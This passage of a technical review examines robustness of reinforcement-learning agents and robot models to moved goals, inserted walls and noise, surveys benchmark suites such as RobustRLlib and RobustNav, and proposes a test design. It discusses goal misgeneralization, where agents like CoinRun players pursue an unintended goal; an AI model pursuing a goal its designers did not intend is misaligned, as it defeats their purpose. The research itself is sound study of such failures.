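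Using many routes helps less here than it does against a closed cell, where the coin-tossing policy clearly beat a fixed route. Suppose the goal on the eight-by-eight grid moves at random to one of the 62 cells other than the start and its old position. Every shortest route to the old goal crosses 13 of these cells, so both policies come across the new goal in 21 per cent of episodes. Tossing coins only spreads the chances more evenly across the cells. The fixed route never reaches the 49 cells off its path, while the coin-tossing policy can reach any cell, though it passes through the top right corner in only 0.8 per cent of episodes.

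To do better, the agent has to perceive the new goal or keep looking for it.

### Using the goal, ignoring it or searching for it

Whether an agent uses a goal it can see may depend on how the simulator describes the goal. Suppose the agent's only input is the direction and distance to the goal, such as "seven right, seven down" at the start. The coin-tossing agent trains with the goal always in the bottom right corner, but on the way it meets every combination of zero to seven right and zero to seven down. If the goal moves to row 3, column 6, the input at the start is "five right, two down". The agent met this input in training, so it goes straight to the goal. Over the 62 new positions, it needs seven moves on average, the fewest possible. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar input, which lists the distances from the agent to the nearest objects of each type.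 For an agent that uses the goal, robustness means that its skill extends to goal positions that did not occur in training.

Now suppose the input gives the agent's cell and the goal's cell as separate coordinates. The goal's coordinates never change during training, so an agent that ignores them earns as much reward as one that uses them. Pusher has this problem, because its 23 inputs include the position of a goal that never moves. If a tester moves the goal, the agent receives the new position but had no reason during training to learn what it means. Robustness depends on what the agent learned to aim for, so a tester needs to record where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds.

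If the input doesn't include the goal, even a perfect agent has to search, and robustness means finding the goal quickly. The best search enters a new cell with every move, for example by winding through the grid row by row. It takes about 32 moves on average and never more than 63. But a single closed cell can stop it, as with the winding path described earlier, so an agent that is excellent at finding moved goals can still fail when the walls change.

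Ashlag and colleagues found that state entropy helped most in the moved-goal test in MiniGrid. If their agents received MiniGrid's standard view, they could see a goal tile nearby, so some failures may have come from ignoring the goal rather than failing to find it.

### The budget for moving a reward

The uncertainty set for state entropy, derived earlier, gives a measure of how large a change a moved goal is. Suppose one of 64 states pays a reward of 1 per step and the adversary moves this reward to another state. The reward falls by 1 in the old state, rises by 1 in the new one and stays the same in the other 62, so the adversary needs a budget of

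$$\epsilon=\alpha\log\frac{e^{1/\alpha}+e^{-1/\alpha}+62}{64}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (only the largest cut counts) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.017 |
| Growing without limit (only the average change counts) | 0 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ the exponential for the old goal is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is far larger than the other 63 terms. At $\alpha=1$ it is 2.7, so averaging over 64 states almost removes its effect. The distance between the two states makes no difference, although an agent that moves randomly around its usual route is much more likely to find a goal next to the old one than one in a far corner.

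With a large $\alpha$, a small budget is therefore enough to include a moved goal in the set, but the guarantee for that set can still be uninformative. The guaranteed reward is the nominal reward minus the budget and minus a penalty of $\alpha(\log S-\mathcal{H}(d^\pi))$. With $\alpha=1$ and a state entropy of 3 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), the penalty is $4.16-3=1.16$. Every state gives a reward of 0 or 1, so the nominal reward per step is at most 1 and the guaranteed reward is below zero, which the actual reward can never be. An agent with this much entropy can spend at most 44 per cent of its time at the goal, so the guarantee is at best about −0.73.

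More entropy shrinks the penalty, but the agent spends less time at the goal. At $\alpha=1$, the best guarantee any policy can have is about 0.01 per step, and the policy that achieves it spends only 4 per cent of its time at the original goal. Changing $\alpha$ cannot help much. With 64 states, at least one gets no more than $1/64$ of the agent's time, and the goal could be there. This limit applies to any agent whose movements don't depend on where the goal is. It matters less when an episode ends at the goal, because the agent then has to get there only once.

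### Agents that see the target and go to the old place

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal the designer did not intend. The lava task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), a suite of small safety tests, is an early test of a related failure. The agent trains on one layout and then faces another in which the lava has shifted. The standard agents tested coped poorly. Altmann and colleagues use a similar pair of layouts with holes, in which the reward is 50 for reaching the target, −1 for each step, and −50 for falling into a hole, which ends the episode. The danger moves in these tasks while the goal stays in place, but the agent can similarly fail by acting on where things used to be.

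Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the goal in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin had always been at the far end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, trained agents could still jump and avoid hazards, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward in training, so the agents had no way to learn which one the designer wanted.

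Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, have shown similar behaviour in recent tests. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a named object into a basket. The models learn by imitating demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Strictly speaking, moving the object to be picked up changes the starting state and not the reward, but it poses the same problem because the target is visible in a place where it never was in training.

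Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found that models with success rates above 90 per cent on the standard tasks often reached for the object's old position after it moved. When they removed the object, the arm still grasped at the place where the object usually stood. The success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, two widely used models, dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and that of the newer $\pi_{0.5}$ did so beyond about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, calculated from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres. They repeated the test with $\pi_{0.5}$ and with their own model, RageVLA, which they had trained on rearranged scenes. The table gives success rates in per cent over 200 episodes per setting, for displacements along the two axes of the tabletop.

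| Displacement | $\pi_{0.5}$, x-axis | $\pi_{0.5}$, y-axis | RageVLA, x-axis | RageVLA, y-axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91 | 92 | 98 | 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61 | 88 | 94 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 | 7 | 86.5 | 49.5 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 0 | 44.5 | 26 |

Without displacement, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded every time and RageVLA 96.5 per cent of the time. With a displacement of 35 centimetres, half of the episodes are impossible for any model, for example because the object is out of reach, but $\pi_{0.5}$ also failed all the episodes that were possible.

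*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller losses. Layout changes cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, from 97.1 to 77.1 per cent, that of $\pi_0$ from 94.2 to 70.4, and that of UniVLA from 95.2 to 34.3. These figures combine episodes with a moved target and episodes with only extra objects on the table. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, extra objects barely affected five of the models, while moving the target reduced their success considerably. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) later reports a score of 82.1 per cent for layout changes, but this also combines the two, so it doesn't measure how well that model handles displacement alone.

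Overall scores are even harder to interpret, because a model can get much of the total by repeating its training movements. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports 98.9 per cent on LIBERO, 88.2 on LIBERO-Plus and 62.2 on LIBERO-PRO for a recent model. But Singh and Kanjilal point out that OpenVLA gets 52 per cent overall on LIBERO-PRO without solving any of the tests in which objects change places or the task changes.

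In *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026), each of four policies succeeded in at most 3 of 20 episodes after a 5-centimetre shift and in none after a 10-centimetre shift. The paper warns that its distance measurements cannot distinguish memorized layouts from other control failures, so these results do not prove that the policies went to the old location.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by recording where the gripper first closed. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied falsified observations.) They tested six models on scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five almost always closed the gripper at the object's old place. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

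Zhang and colleagues then examined whether $\pi_{0.5}$ had failed to locate the moved object or had located it but gone elsewhere. The parts of the network that process the object's name draw heavily on the image region containing the moved object, so information about its new position is available. The instruction can affect the arm's movement directly or through those image regions. They blocked one pathway at a time and counted gripper closings on the moved object, excluding any that could have been returns to another task's old position. With neither pathway blocked, there were 29 in 200 episodes. Blocking the pathway through the image reduced them to 0, and blocking the direct pathway raised them to 64.

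This is unusually direct evidence that a model can locate a target, partly act on that information and still go mostly to the target's old position. In the original scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, because both pathways lead to the same place when nothing has moved. Testing only in those scenes would not reveal the conflict. $\pi_0$ never reached the moved object when either pathway was blocked, and its processing of the name did not follow the object to its new position. The object is in $\pi_0$'s camera image, but the model may be unable to match the object to its name.

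### Breaking the link between a goal and its usual place

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a robust training method for spurious correlations, in which two parts of the state are correlated during training only because a hidden factor affects both. For example, a self-driving car may train in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night because of people's habits, and then drive badly when a special event fills the roads at night. In CoinRun, the hidden factor is the level generator, which puts the coin at the end of the level.

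In their formulation, each part $i$ of the next state depends on the current state, the action and a hidden factor $c_t$:

$$s^i_{t+1}\sim P^i(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,c_t),\qquad c_t\sim P^c_t.$$

The adversary can change the distribution $P^c_t$ within a budget, but not the functions $P^i$. One change to the hidden factor can alter several parts of the state together, which a separate budget for each state and action cannot represent. The adversary still chooses separately at each time step, so the change need not persist.

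Ding and colleagues prove that when the adversary's budget for the hidden factor is above one half in total variation, there are tasks in which an ordinary robust policy's worst-case total reward is at least $T/8$ lower than that of their policy. Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the reward per step is at most 1. The result holds however large a ball around the nominal kernel the ordinary method uses. The theorem does not show how common such tasks are.

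The hidden factor is unknown in practice, so their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates its effects using recorded experience:

1. It picks a recorded state and one part of it, such as the brightness.
2. It looks for another recorded state that differs as much as possible in this part and as little as possible in the rest, and copies the value from there.
3. A learned model predicts the next state and reward for the altered state. A penalty encourages it to use few inputs, so that it drops irrelevant ones.
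4. The agent trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

The swap can only use values that occurred in training. If the goal never moved, as in Pusher, every recorded state contains the same goal position and swapping changes nothing. If CoinRun levels vary in length, a swap can separate the coin from the end of the level, but the model must then predict a reward for a combination it has never seen. The training data are equally consistent with a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end, so the model may predict the wrong one.

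Ding and colleagues tested RSC-SAC on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, changing a correlation in each task after training. On a scale where 1 is an ordinary agent's score before the change, RSC-SAC scored between 0.61 and 1.04 afterwards, and the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81. They also tested an agent trained against a learned adversary that falsifies observations. It did better than the ordinary agent on four tasks and worse on the other four, mostly by small margins, and never scored above 0.61.

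On Lift, one of the robot-arm tasks, training with random noise raised the score from 0.77 to 0.96 when the researchers added a little noise in the test. But when they changed the correlation, an agent trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.31, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary agent. These experiments support the claim that robustness to small disturbances may not carry over to structured changes, but they involved correlations between parts of the state, not obstacles.

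Later work on robot models has tried to break the link by moving objects during training, with mixed results. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent on tests with changed camera positions, but only from 68.7 to 77.6 per cent on tests with changed layouts.

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained a small model, SmolVLA, to pick up a named object from a set of five. When each object stayed within its own small region, the model succeeded 90 per cent of the time. When objects could be anywhere on the table in both training and testing, it succeeded 2 per cent of the time, even after 100,000 demonstrations. In another experiment, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during testing. Success fell from 44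 per cent to 0, but the arm still picked up some object in 31 per cent of episodes, down from 57 per cent. The model had kept some of its grasping skill but could no longer find the right object.

RageVLA did much better after training on about 130,000 rearranged demonstrations, but it also receives a list of objects and their positions from a separate vision system. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in this list and left the camera images unchanged, success in the original scenes fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, so the model does use these positions. They did not test the varied data and the object list separately. Emukpere and colleagues' result suggests that varied data alone may not be enough, although the two teams used different models and tasks.

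Zhang and colleagues instead correct the model while it is running, without further training. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps, each of which follows a predicted velocity $v$. Their method recomputes $v$ with each pathway blocked in turn. The differences give the contribution $v_g$ of the object's name acting through the main camera image and the contribution $v_d$ of the direct pathway. The model then follows

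$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-v_d,$$

where $a$ sets how much to strengthen the pathway through the image. On LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with swapped positions, this raised the share of episodes in which the arm reached the right object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

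## What existing robustness benchmarks measure

Most of the obstacle tests described so far come from single papers, and each team built its own walls and chose its own comparison agents. Benchmark suites run many methods on the same changed environments, so they would be a natural place to test whether adversarially trained agents cope with walls. Their usefulness for this depends on what they change, how often the simulator resamples the change, and whether any test puts a wall or other obstacle in the agent's way.

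Two of the six main suites, Robust-Gymnasium (Gu et al.) and RobustRLlib (Chen et al.), were mentioned earlier. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin et al., 2024) covers six MuJoCo tasks, and *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman et al., 2021) tests robots that find their way through simulated apartments. The other two are the Real-World RL suite (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2020) and ODRL (Lyu et al., 2024), which concerns transfer between environments with different dynamics.

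The table's entries for the Real-World RL suite and ODRL are based on a comparison by Chen and colleagues. They count how many of four parts of a task each suite changes (observations, actions, transitions and rewards), but their comparison has no column for walls. They also record whether a suite changes scenes or moves goals, and mark both suites as lacking such tests. Either suite might still include tests with new walls, because a new wall could count as a change in transitions.

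| Suite | What it changes | How often the change is redrawn | Inserted wall or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | Three of the four parts, and delays | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |
| ODRL | One of the four parts (transitions) | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |
| RRLS | Physical parameters, or forces on the body | Parameters stay fixed during a test, forces can change at every step | In neither kind of change |
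| Robust-Gymnasium | All four parts | Every step, or at fixed or random intervals | Not among the pictured examples (wind, gravity, torso length) |
| RobustNav | Camera images and the robot's movements | Every step or every episode | In none of the 11 kinds of change, but every test uses a new apartment |
| RobustRLlib | All four parts, delays, appearance and goals | Every step, every episode, never, or on a schedule | In none of the 273 configurations |

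The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes two of these suites, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium, as young libraries with few users so far. A test may therefore be missing from them just because nobody has added it yet.

### Changes that last but have no location

The suites test more than per-step noise. RRLS lets a tester change one, two or three physical parameters at once and keep them changed. Some parameters have a very wide range, such as the humanoid's torso mass, which can be set anywhere from 0.1 to 16.

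Zouitine and colleagues call these uncertainty sets non-rectangular. The sets are coupled, as a set of walls is, because one torso mass affects the transitions in every state. But torso mass and gravity are the same wherever the robot goes, so a method can do well on a coupled set without being exposed to a local change.

RRLS includes only training methods that can sample from the whole uncertainty set. Its scores therefore measure protection against changes the designer foresaw. They do not show how these methods compare with an agent trained only in the nominal environment, such as one trained with an entropy bonus.

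In Robust-Gymnasium, the tester chooses one of eleven task groups, which part of the interaction to disturb, and how often to disturb it. Gu and colleagues run some evaluations with the disturbance present in both training and testing, and others with it present only in testing. Only the second kind could show how an agent copes with an unexpected wall.

### New apartments and broken motors

RobustNav comes closest to testing layouts. Its agents train in 60 simulated apartments and are tested in 15 others. In the easier of two tasks, the robot drives to given coordinates using a position sensor and a compass. With a colour camera and no disturbance, it succeeds in 98.8 per cent of 1,100 episodes.

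Training in many apartments evidently taught the agent to get round walls it had never seen, but it can see these walls when it meets them and has had plenty of practice with similar ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report no scores from the training apartments, so their results do not show how much a new layout lowers the score. Every disturbed test also uses new apartments, so its score differs from the undisturbed score of 98.8 per cent only because of the disturbance.

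Two of the disturbances differ mainly in how long the error persists. Both change how far the robot moves and turns with each action. In the constant version, the simulator draws an error of 5, 10 or 15 centimetres, or of 5, 10 or 15 degrees, in either direction, and keeps it for the whole episode. In the other version, it redraws the distance and angle at every step, with standard deviations of 10 centimetres and 10 degrees. The constant errors have standard deviations of 10.8 centimetres and 10.8 degrees, so the errors in the two versions are almost the same size.

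The constant error reduced success to 92.8 per cent and the redrawn error reduced it to 94.7. For an agent that also had a depth camera, success fell from 98.5 per cent to 93.4 and 96.7 respectively. The constant error therefore did slightly more harm, as lasting errors did in Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues' box-pushing experiment. The gap for the agent with only a colour camera is small enough to be due to chance, and neither error clearly hurt that agent in the harder task of finding a named object.

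The redrawn error also represents a local change as noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used it to stand for areas of high and low friction within an apartment, because their simulator did not support several friction zones in one scene. A real slippery patch stays in place, but in this test the robot can cross the same spot twice and slip only once.

A much more damaging disturbance disables one of the two turning actions for the whole episode. Success then falls to 20.6 per cent, with or without the depth camera. The robot can still face in any direction, because eleven left turns of 30 degrees have the same effect as one right turn, but the agents usually failed to make up for the lost action in this way. The disturbance resembles a wall with a gap, because an action that used to work now fails completely while a longer way of getting the same result remains.

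This is some evidence that agents trained in the ordinary way have trouble with sudden, complete failures, even when they have a memory and have trained in many layouts. But it doesn't test a failure confined to one part of the environment. The broken motor fails everywhere, so the agent can discover the fault at its first turn and never has to work out where it applies.

### RobustRLlib's 273 configurations

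RobustRLlib is the most recent of the six and the broadest in its choice of methods. It contains 17 robust algorithms, two of which also try to respect a safety limit, and six standard ones for comparison. Chen and colleagues describe every shift by the same seven items:

- its source, such as the observations or the dynamics,
- the factor that changes, such as gravity,
- the mode, for example random or adversarial,
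- the magnitude,
- the rule for redrawing it,
- an optional schedule,
- a random seed.

The rule for when a perturbation is redrawn distinguishes noise from lasting change. Sensor noise is redrawn at every step, while a sensor bias lasts for an episode. Randomly drawn physical parameters change when the simulator resets, and parameters the tester sets directly stay fixed. Pushes recur at intervals.

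None of the seven items describes how a shift varies from place to place. The toolbox can move a named object or goal by a chosen distance, so a tester could presumably move an obstacle already in the simulator, but none of the listed configurations does this.

The 273 configurations come from three sets of tests. The main set has 220, split evenly between agents that learn by interacting with the simulator and agents that learn from recorded data. Another 44 compare kinds of shift on Hopper, and the last nine, on Hopper and Pusher, include combinations of several shifts. Chen and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. They paired the episodes by using the same evaluation seed for every policy, so chance accounts for less of the difference between methods.

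Of the 220 main configurations, 206 change a physical property such as gravity, body size, motor strength or friction. Six add wind, and eight alter the agent's actions to work against it. The most local change, a stiffer door latch, affects only one object. The main results therefore mostly concern changes that last for the whole episode and apply everywhere.

The robust methods as a group scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest of four perturbation levels, and 5.1 points more at the strongest. On this scale, 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert or another reference. On Hopper, for example, the mildest level changes gravity by 10 per cent and the strongest by 40 per cent.

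The narrowing advantage suggests that current robust methods help least when the shift is largest. But both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew, so an advantage half as large in points may still be a similar share of the remaining score. The mildest level also overlaps with some agents' training. The version of domain randomization used on Hopper varies gravity, body size and motor strength by up to 10 per cent during training, so only the stronger levels test that method on unfamiliar values.

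Part of the advantage also comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Three methods that learn to predict future states from recorded data scored 9.8 points more than the average standard method. They scored only 2.5 points more than IQL, the standard algorithm that all three extend, and the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The gains over base algorithms were larger for methods that learn in the simulator, at 5.5 points for those that change the learning rule and 6.6 for those that disturb the simulator.

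### Intended targets and a goal moved by 25 centimetres

The 44 Hopper configurations test whether a method works best against the kind of shift it was designed for, and sometimes it does. Domain randomization did best on changed dynamics, its intended target, but also on delayed actions. An agent trained against falsified observations did best on both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. From these results, Chen and colleagues drew the conclusion mentioned earlier, that a method's intended target does not reliably predict its strengths.

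The ranking could depend partly on the amount of training. The agent trained against falsified observations had about 5 million steps, compared with 1 million for the agent trained with domain randomization, because each followed the usual practice for its algorithm.

Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method that learns in the simulator and the strongest that learns from recorded data under several shifts, first separately and then together. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delays reduced the agents' scores by about two thirds on Hopper, where a late movement can cause a fall. With all the shifts together, both methods scored less than half as much as they did without any shifts.

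On Pusher, one of the shifts moved the goal diagonally by 0.25 metres, and the score fell by about a quarter. A calculation suggests that the agents did not cope well with the move. In the usual version of Pusher, the reward at each step falls by 1 point for each metre between the cylinder and the goal. If an agent ignored the move and pushed the cylinder exactly as before, the distance to the goal would grow by at most 0.25 metres at each of the 100 steps, so the agent would lose at most 25 points of reward. On RobustRLlib's scale, where 122 points of reward separate a random policy from the reference agent, that is about 20 points out of 100.

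An agent that ignored the new goal could therefore have lost nearly as much as these agents. The score alone does not show where the agent was heading, which was also true of several of the moved-goal tests in the previous section.

### What an average over shifts leaves out

RobustRLlib averages its main scores over the configurations for each factor, then over the factors for each task, and then over the tasks. A wall added as a fourth factor in PointMaze, one of the six tasks for agents that learn in the simulator, would contribute one twenty-fourth of the overall score. An agent that scored 80 on everything else and 0 against the wall would still score 76.7 overall. That loss of 3.3 points is smaller than the 5.1-point advantage of the robust methods at the strongest level.

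In PointMaze, a ball has to find its way through a maze. The tests change the ball's motor strength, its friction or its actions, but leave the walls where they were in training. Someone who read only the list of tasks could easily assume that the walls change too.

Averages within one source of shift also mix time scales. The five dynamics tests on Hopper are a motor that is weak for the whole episode, one that weakens gradually, one whose strength rises and falls, an occasional push, and noise redrawn at every step. Three of the five involve motor strength, which domain randomization varied in training. Domain randomization's lead on dynamics is therefore partly due to training on a similar kind of change, and it does not show whether the method handles persistent perturbations better in general.

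A benchmark that scored walls separately would still need more than one measure, because an agent that reaches the goal by repeatedly driving into a wall could have the same success rate as one that avoids it. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a robot arm that opens a drawer. An agent trained with domain randomization matched the 99.6 per cent success of a method designed for safety, but none of its episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, compared with 84 per cent for the safer method.

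The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. In tests of the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$, the strongest blur changed the camera images by only 13 per cent but cut performance to a third. Changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. A tester therefore cannot place a wall on the same four-level scale as gravity and use its level to predict the loss in performance.

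The suites give good evidence that robust methods help, on average, with lasting changes to a robot's body or surroundings, including some changes the methods were not designed for. But in RRLS, RobustNav and RobustRLlib, no agent meets a new wall in an environment where it trained without one. The suites therefore don't support the claim that adversarially trained agents fail at walls, and a high score in them is no evidence that an agent would get round a new one.

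### Pac-Man with noise and with different walls

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain the missing comparison, because its environments differ both in random noise and in the position of walls. The researchers built 60 versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They asked whether an agent that will play in a noisy game should train with noise or could do better by training without it, as a tennis player might practise indoors for an outdoor match.

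To add noise, they change the table of transition probabilities. If $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a given action leads from state $i$ to state $j$, the new probability is

$$\tilde T_{ij}=\frac{|S|\,T_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j\delta_{ij}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and each $\delta_{ij}$ is a random number from a normal distribution around 0. The standard deviation is 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. The simulator draws these numbers before each game, so the altered probabilities persist for the whole game, although the outcomes of individual moves still vary.

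Unlike the changes a wall makes, the changes this noise makes at neighbouring cells are unrelated, because each $\delta_{ij}$ is independent. The noise also opens transitions instead of closing them as a wall does. Previously impossible outcomes can now happen occasionally, and previously certain ones remain very likely. The formula as printed can produce negative probabilities. If the software replaces these with zero, about 4 per cent of moves under low noise and about 17 per cent under high noise lead to a normally impossible state, but no route closes at either level.

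In each comparison, one agent trained in the noisy game and another in the noise-free game, and both then played the noisy game. Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 trained agents, each trained on 1,000 games. In many versions of the game, the agent trained without noise scored higher. The same happened when agents trained with ghosts that moved at random and then faced ghosts that could teleport.

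Bono and colleagues used three Pac-Man mazes, which differ in size, wall positions and food placement, to check that the effect was not specific to one maze. In every comparison they report, the agents trained and played in the same maze, so the results cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of a new wall.

Testing in a new maze would not have worked for most of these agents, because they store a separate value for each state. The description of a state includes the map of the maze, so they would have no learned values for a maze with different walls. An earlier version of the paper, *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), also reports results for DQN, which uses a neural network and can in principle exploit similarities between states. Those tests again vary the noise and the ghosts.

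Bono and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of when noise-free training works. They compared the state-action pairs each agent had tried and found that the two agents' experience tended to overlap less where the noise-free agent did worse. Their correlations between this difference in experience and the reward gap (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong) have the opposite sign from what this pattern implies, at least as they define the gap, so the direction needs checking. If the explanation is right, it gives little reason to expect the benefit to extend to walls, because a wall across an agent's usual route sends it into cells it may hardly have visited in training.

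## How to build a test that separates walls from noise

To find out whether adversarially trained agents fail at walls, a tester must change one property of the disturbance at a time. None of the obstacle tests described so far does this. In Ashlag and colleagues' experiments, for example, both the wall and the scattered blocks last for the whole episode. The design proposed below combines published procedures with new parts. Its success rates for the eight-by-eight grid are calculations, not experimental results.

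### Two factors and four conditions

The simulator either draws a new map of closed cells at every step or keeps one map for the whole episode. On each map, cells close either independently or together with their neighbours. Combining these two choices gives four conditions.

| | Cells unrelated | Neighbouring cells close together |
|---|---|---|
| New map at every step | Per-step noise | Flickering patches |
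| One map per episode | Scattered blocks | Walls and solid patches |

A closed cell only refuses entry, so an agent standing in a cell when it closes can still leave.

The two conditions in the top row are the same for an agent that cannot see the map and tries to enter one cell per step. Each map is independent of the last, so if each cell is closed equally often in both conditions, a move fails with the same probability whatever happened before. The tester can use this as a check, because a clear difference between the two conditions would point to a fault in the simulator or to unequal closing rates. Spatial correlation can therefore affect such an agent only if the map persists. An agent that sees the surrounding cells, or whose body touches several at once, could be affected in the top row too.

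### A generator for the maps

The generator should change how strongly neighbouring cells go together without changing how many cells are closed. It can do this in four steps:

1. Give every cell a random number from a smooth Gaussian field, in which the numbers at places $x$ and $y$ have the correlation $\exp\!\big(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\ell^2\big)$. The correlation length $\ell$ is measured in cells.
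2. Keep the start and the goal open, rank the other cells by their numbers, and close the highest fraction $p$. On the eight-by-eight grid, closing six of the 62 cells gives a $p$ of about 0.1.
3. Search for a path from start to goal, and discard the map if there is none.
4. Keep the map for the whole episode, or replace it at every step.

For the unrelated cells, the simulator draws every number independently and leaves the other steps as they are.

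In *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields*, Zhou and Ceyhan (2025) use the same correlation formula to study a traveller who must cross a region of possible obstacles, some of which are false alarms. They criticise earlier models for assuming that blockages are independent. Their field sets the probability that each obstacle is real, so two neighbours with the same probability can still turn out differently. Closing the highest-ranked cells removes this extra randomness and fixes the exact number of closed cells.

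Suppose a tenth of the cells on a large map are closed. If each cell is closed independently, a neighbour of a closed cell is also closed 10 per cent of the time. This rises to about 39 per cent with a correlation length of 1 and 66 per cent with a length of 2.

*Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (Perille, Truong and colleagues, 2020) describes a map generator for robot navigation that shows why the ranking step matters. The generator fills 15 to 30 per cent of a 30-by-30 grid at random, then smooths the grid two to four times. Each round of smoothing fills cells with at least five filled neighbours out of eight and clears cells with at most one. The results look more like real obstacles than random blocks do, but smoothing also changes how much of the map is filled. If all cells update at once, the first round reduces a fill of 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. A tester who varied the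 amount of smoothing would therefore change both the arrangement of the obstacles and the share of the map they fill.

The field in step 1 produces roundish patches, which an agent can often walk around. The tester can make them more like walls by using a long correlation length in one direction and a short one in the other. With lengths of 4 cells and half a cell, the numbers in neighbouring cells have a correlation of 0.97 along the wall and 0.14 across it. The direction should vary from map to map, because otherwise an agent could do well just by having a habit that suits one direction.

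### What "equally severe" should mean

To show that walls are worse than noise, a tester needs to compare walls and noise of similar severity. There are at least three reasonable ways to match their severity, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

The simplest method is to close the same fraction of cells in every case. The table compares two agents that each follow one fixed shortest route, with six cells closed each time. The patch is two cells by three and can lie anywhere that leaves the start and goal open. The wall is the one described earlier, with a gap at each end.

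| Six closed cells | Success, staircase route | Success, top and right edges |
|---|---|---|
| New random cells at every step, no time limit | 100% | 100% |
| Random cells, held | 23% | 23% |
| Compact patch, held | 40% | 75% |
| Vertical wall, held | 0% | 100% |

Keeping the map fixed hurts both agents if the closed cells are scattered, but grouping those cells into a patch makes the task easier for both. This is expected in general, because clustered cells leave larger areas completely open, so a given route is more likely to avoid them. Clustering the cells into a wall makes the task harder for the staircase agent only because the wall always lies across its path. A tester would therefore conclude that correlation helps if they compared scattered cells with patches, but that it is disastrous if they used the wall and staircase agents.

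Matching maps by the length of the shortest open path avoids comparing a trivial obstacle with one that forces a long detour, but it doesn't distinguish between the maps here. The patch and the wall leave a fourteen-move route open wherever they are placed, and six random cells almost always do too, so nearly every map counts as no harder than the empty grid. Yet the staircase agent never gets past the wall. Path length measures how far an agent must travel if it has a map, so it misses the difficulty of finding the way without one.

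The third option is to match the harm done to a plain agent, one trained in the empty grid without any robust method. Suppose the plain agent follows a fixed shortest route and has 28 steps. Three random cells that stay closed reduce its success rate to 49 per cent. To do the same damage with maps redrawn at every step, the simulator must close about 54 per cent of the cells each time, or roughly 33 cells instead of three. Comparing methods at these settings is fair in the sense that each has the same loss to recover. But the tester can no longer measure whether walls or noise hurt the plain agent more, because the settings make the harm equal. The match also depends on which route the plain agent learned.

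Perille and colleagues measure difficulty in a similar way, using two standard route planners in place of a plain agent. They ran each planner five times per map, added 30 seconds whenever the robot failed to arrive, and divided the average travel time by the length of the path. In these simulated runs both planners were given a map of the obstacles, so the measure leaves out the time lost to an unexpected wall. A test with hidden walls needs reference agents that aren't given the map either.

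The best solution is to run every condition at several values of $p$ and publish the whole curve. Readers can then compare methods at equal closed fractions or at equal harm to the plain agent. If a method has an advantage in only one of these comparisons, the tester should report that as the result. If the tester picks settings by their effect on plain agents, the final comparison should use different agents and maps.

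### Solvable maps and the best possible score

Without a path search to check that the goal can be reached, some failures are caused by the map rather than the agent. Ashlag and colleagues describe no such search for their seven scattered blocks, which close both neighbours of the start or both neighbours of the goal in about 2 per cent of draws. That is too rare to affect their comparison much, and it affects all agents equally. With 25 of the 62 cells closed at random, this happens in 29 per cent of draws.

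Perille and colleagues use a flood fill, which spreads outwards from the start through open cells, and discard any map where it doesn't reach the goal. This changes the test because the remaining maps have fewer closed cells around the start and goal. The rejection rate can also differ between scattered and clustered cells even if $p$ is the same. The tester should therefore report the rejection rate for each condition and how often each cell is closed in the remaining maps.

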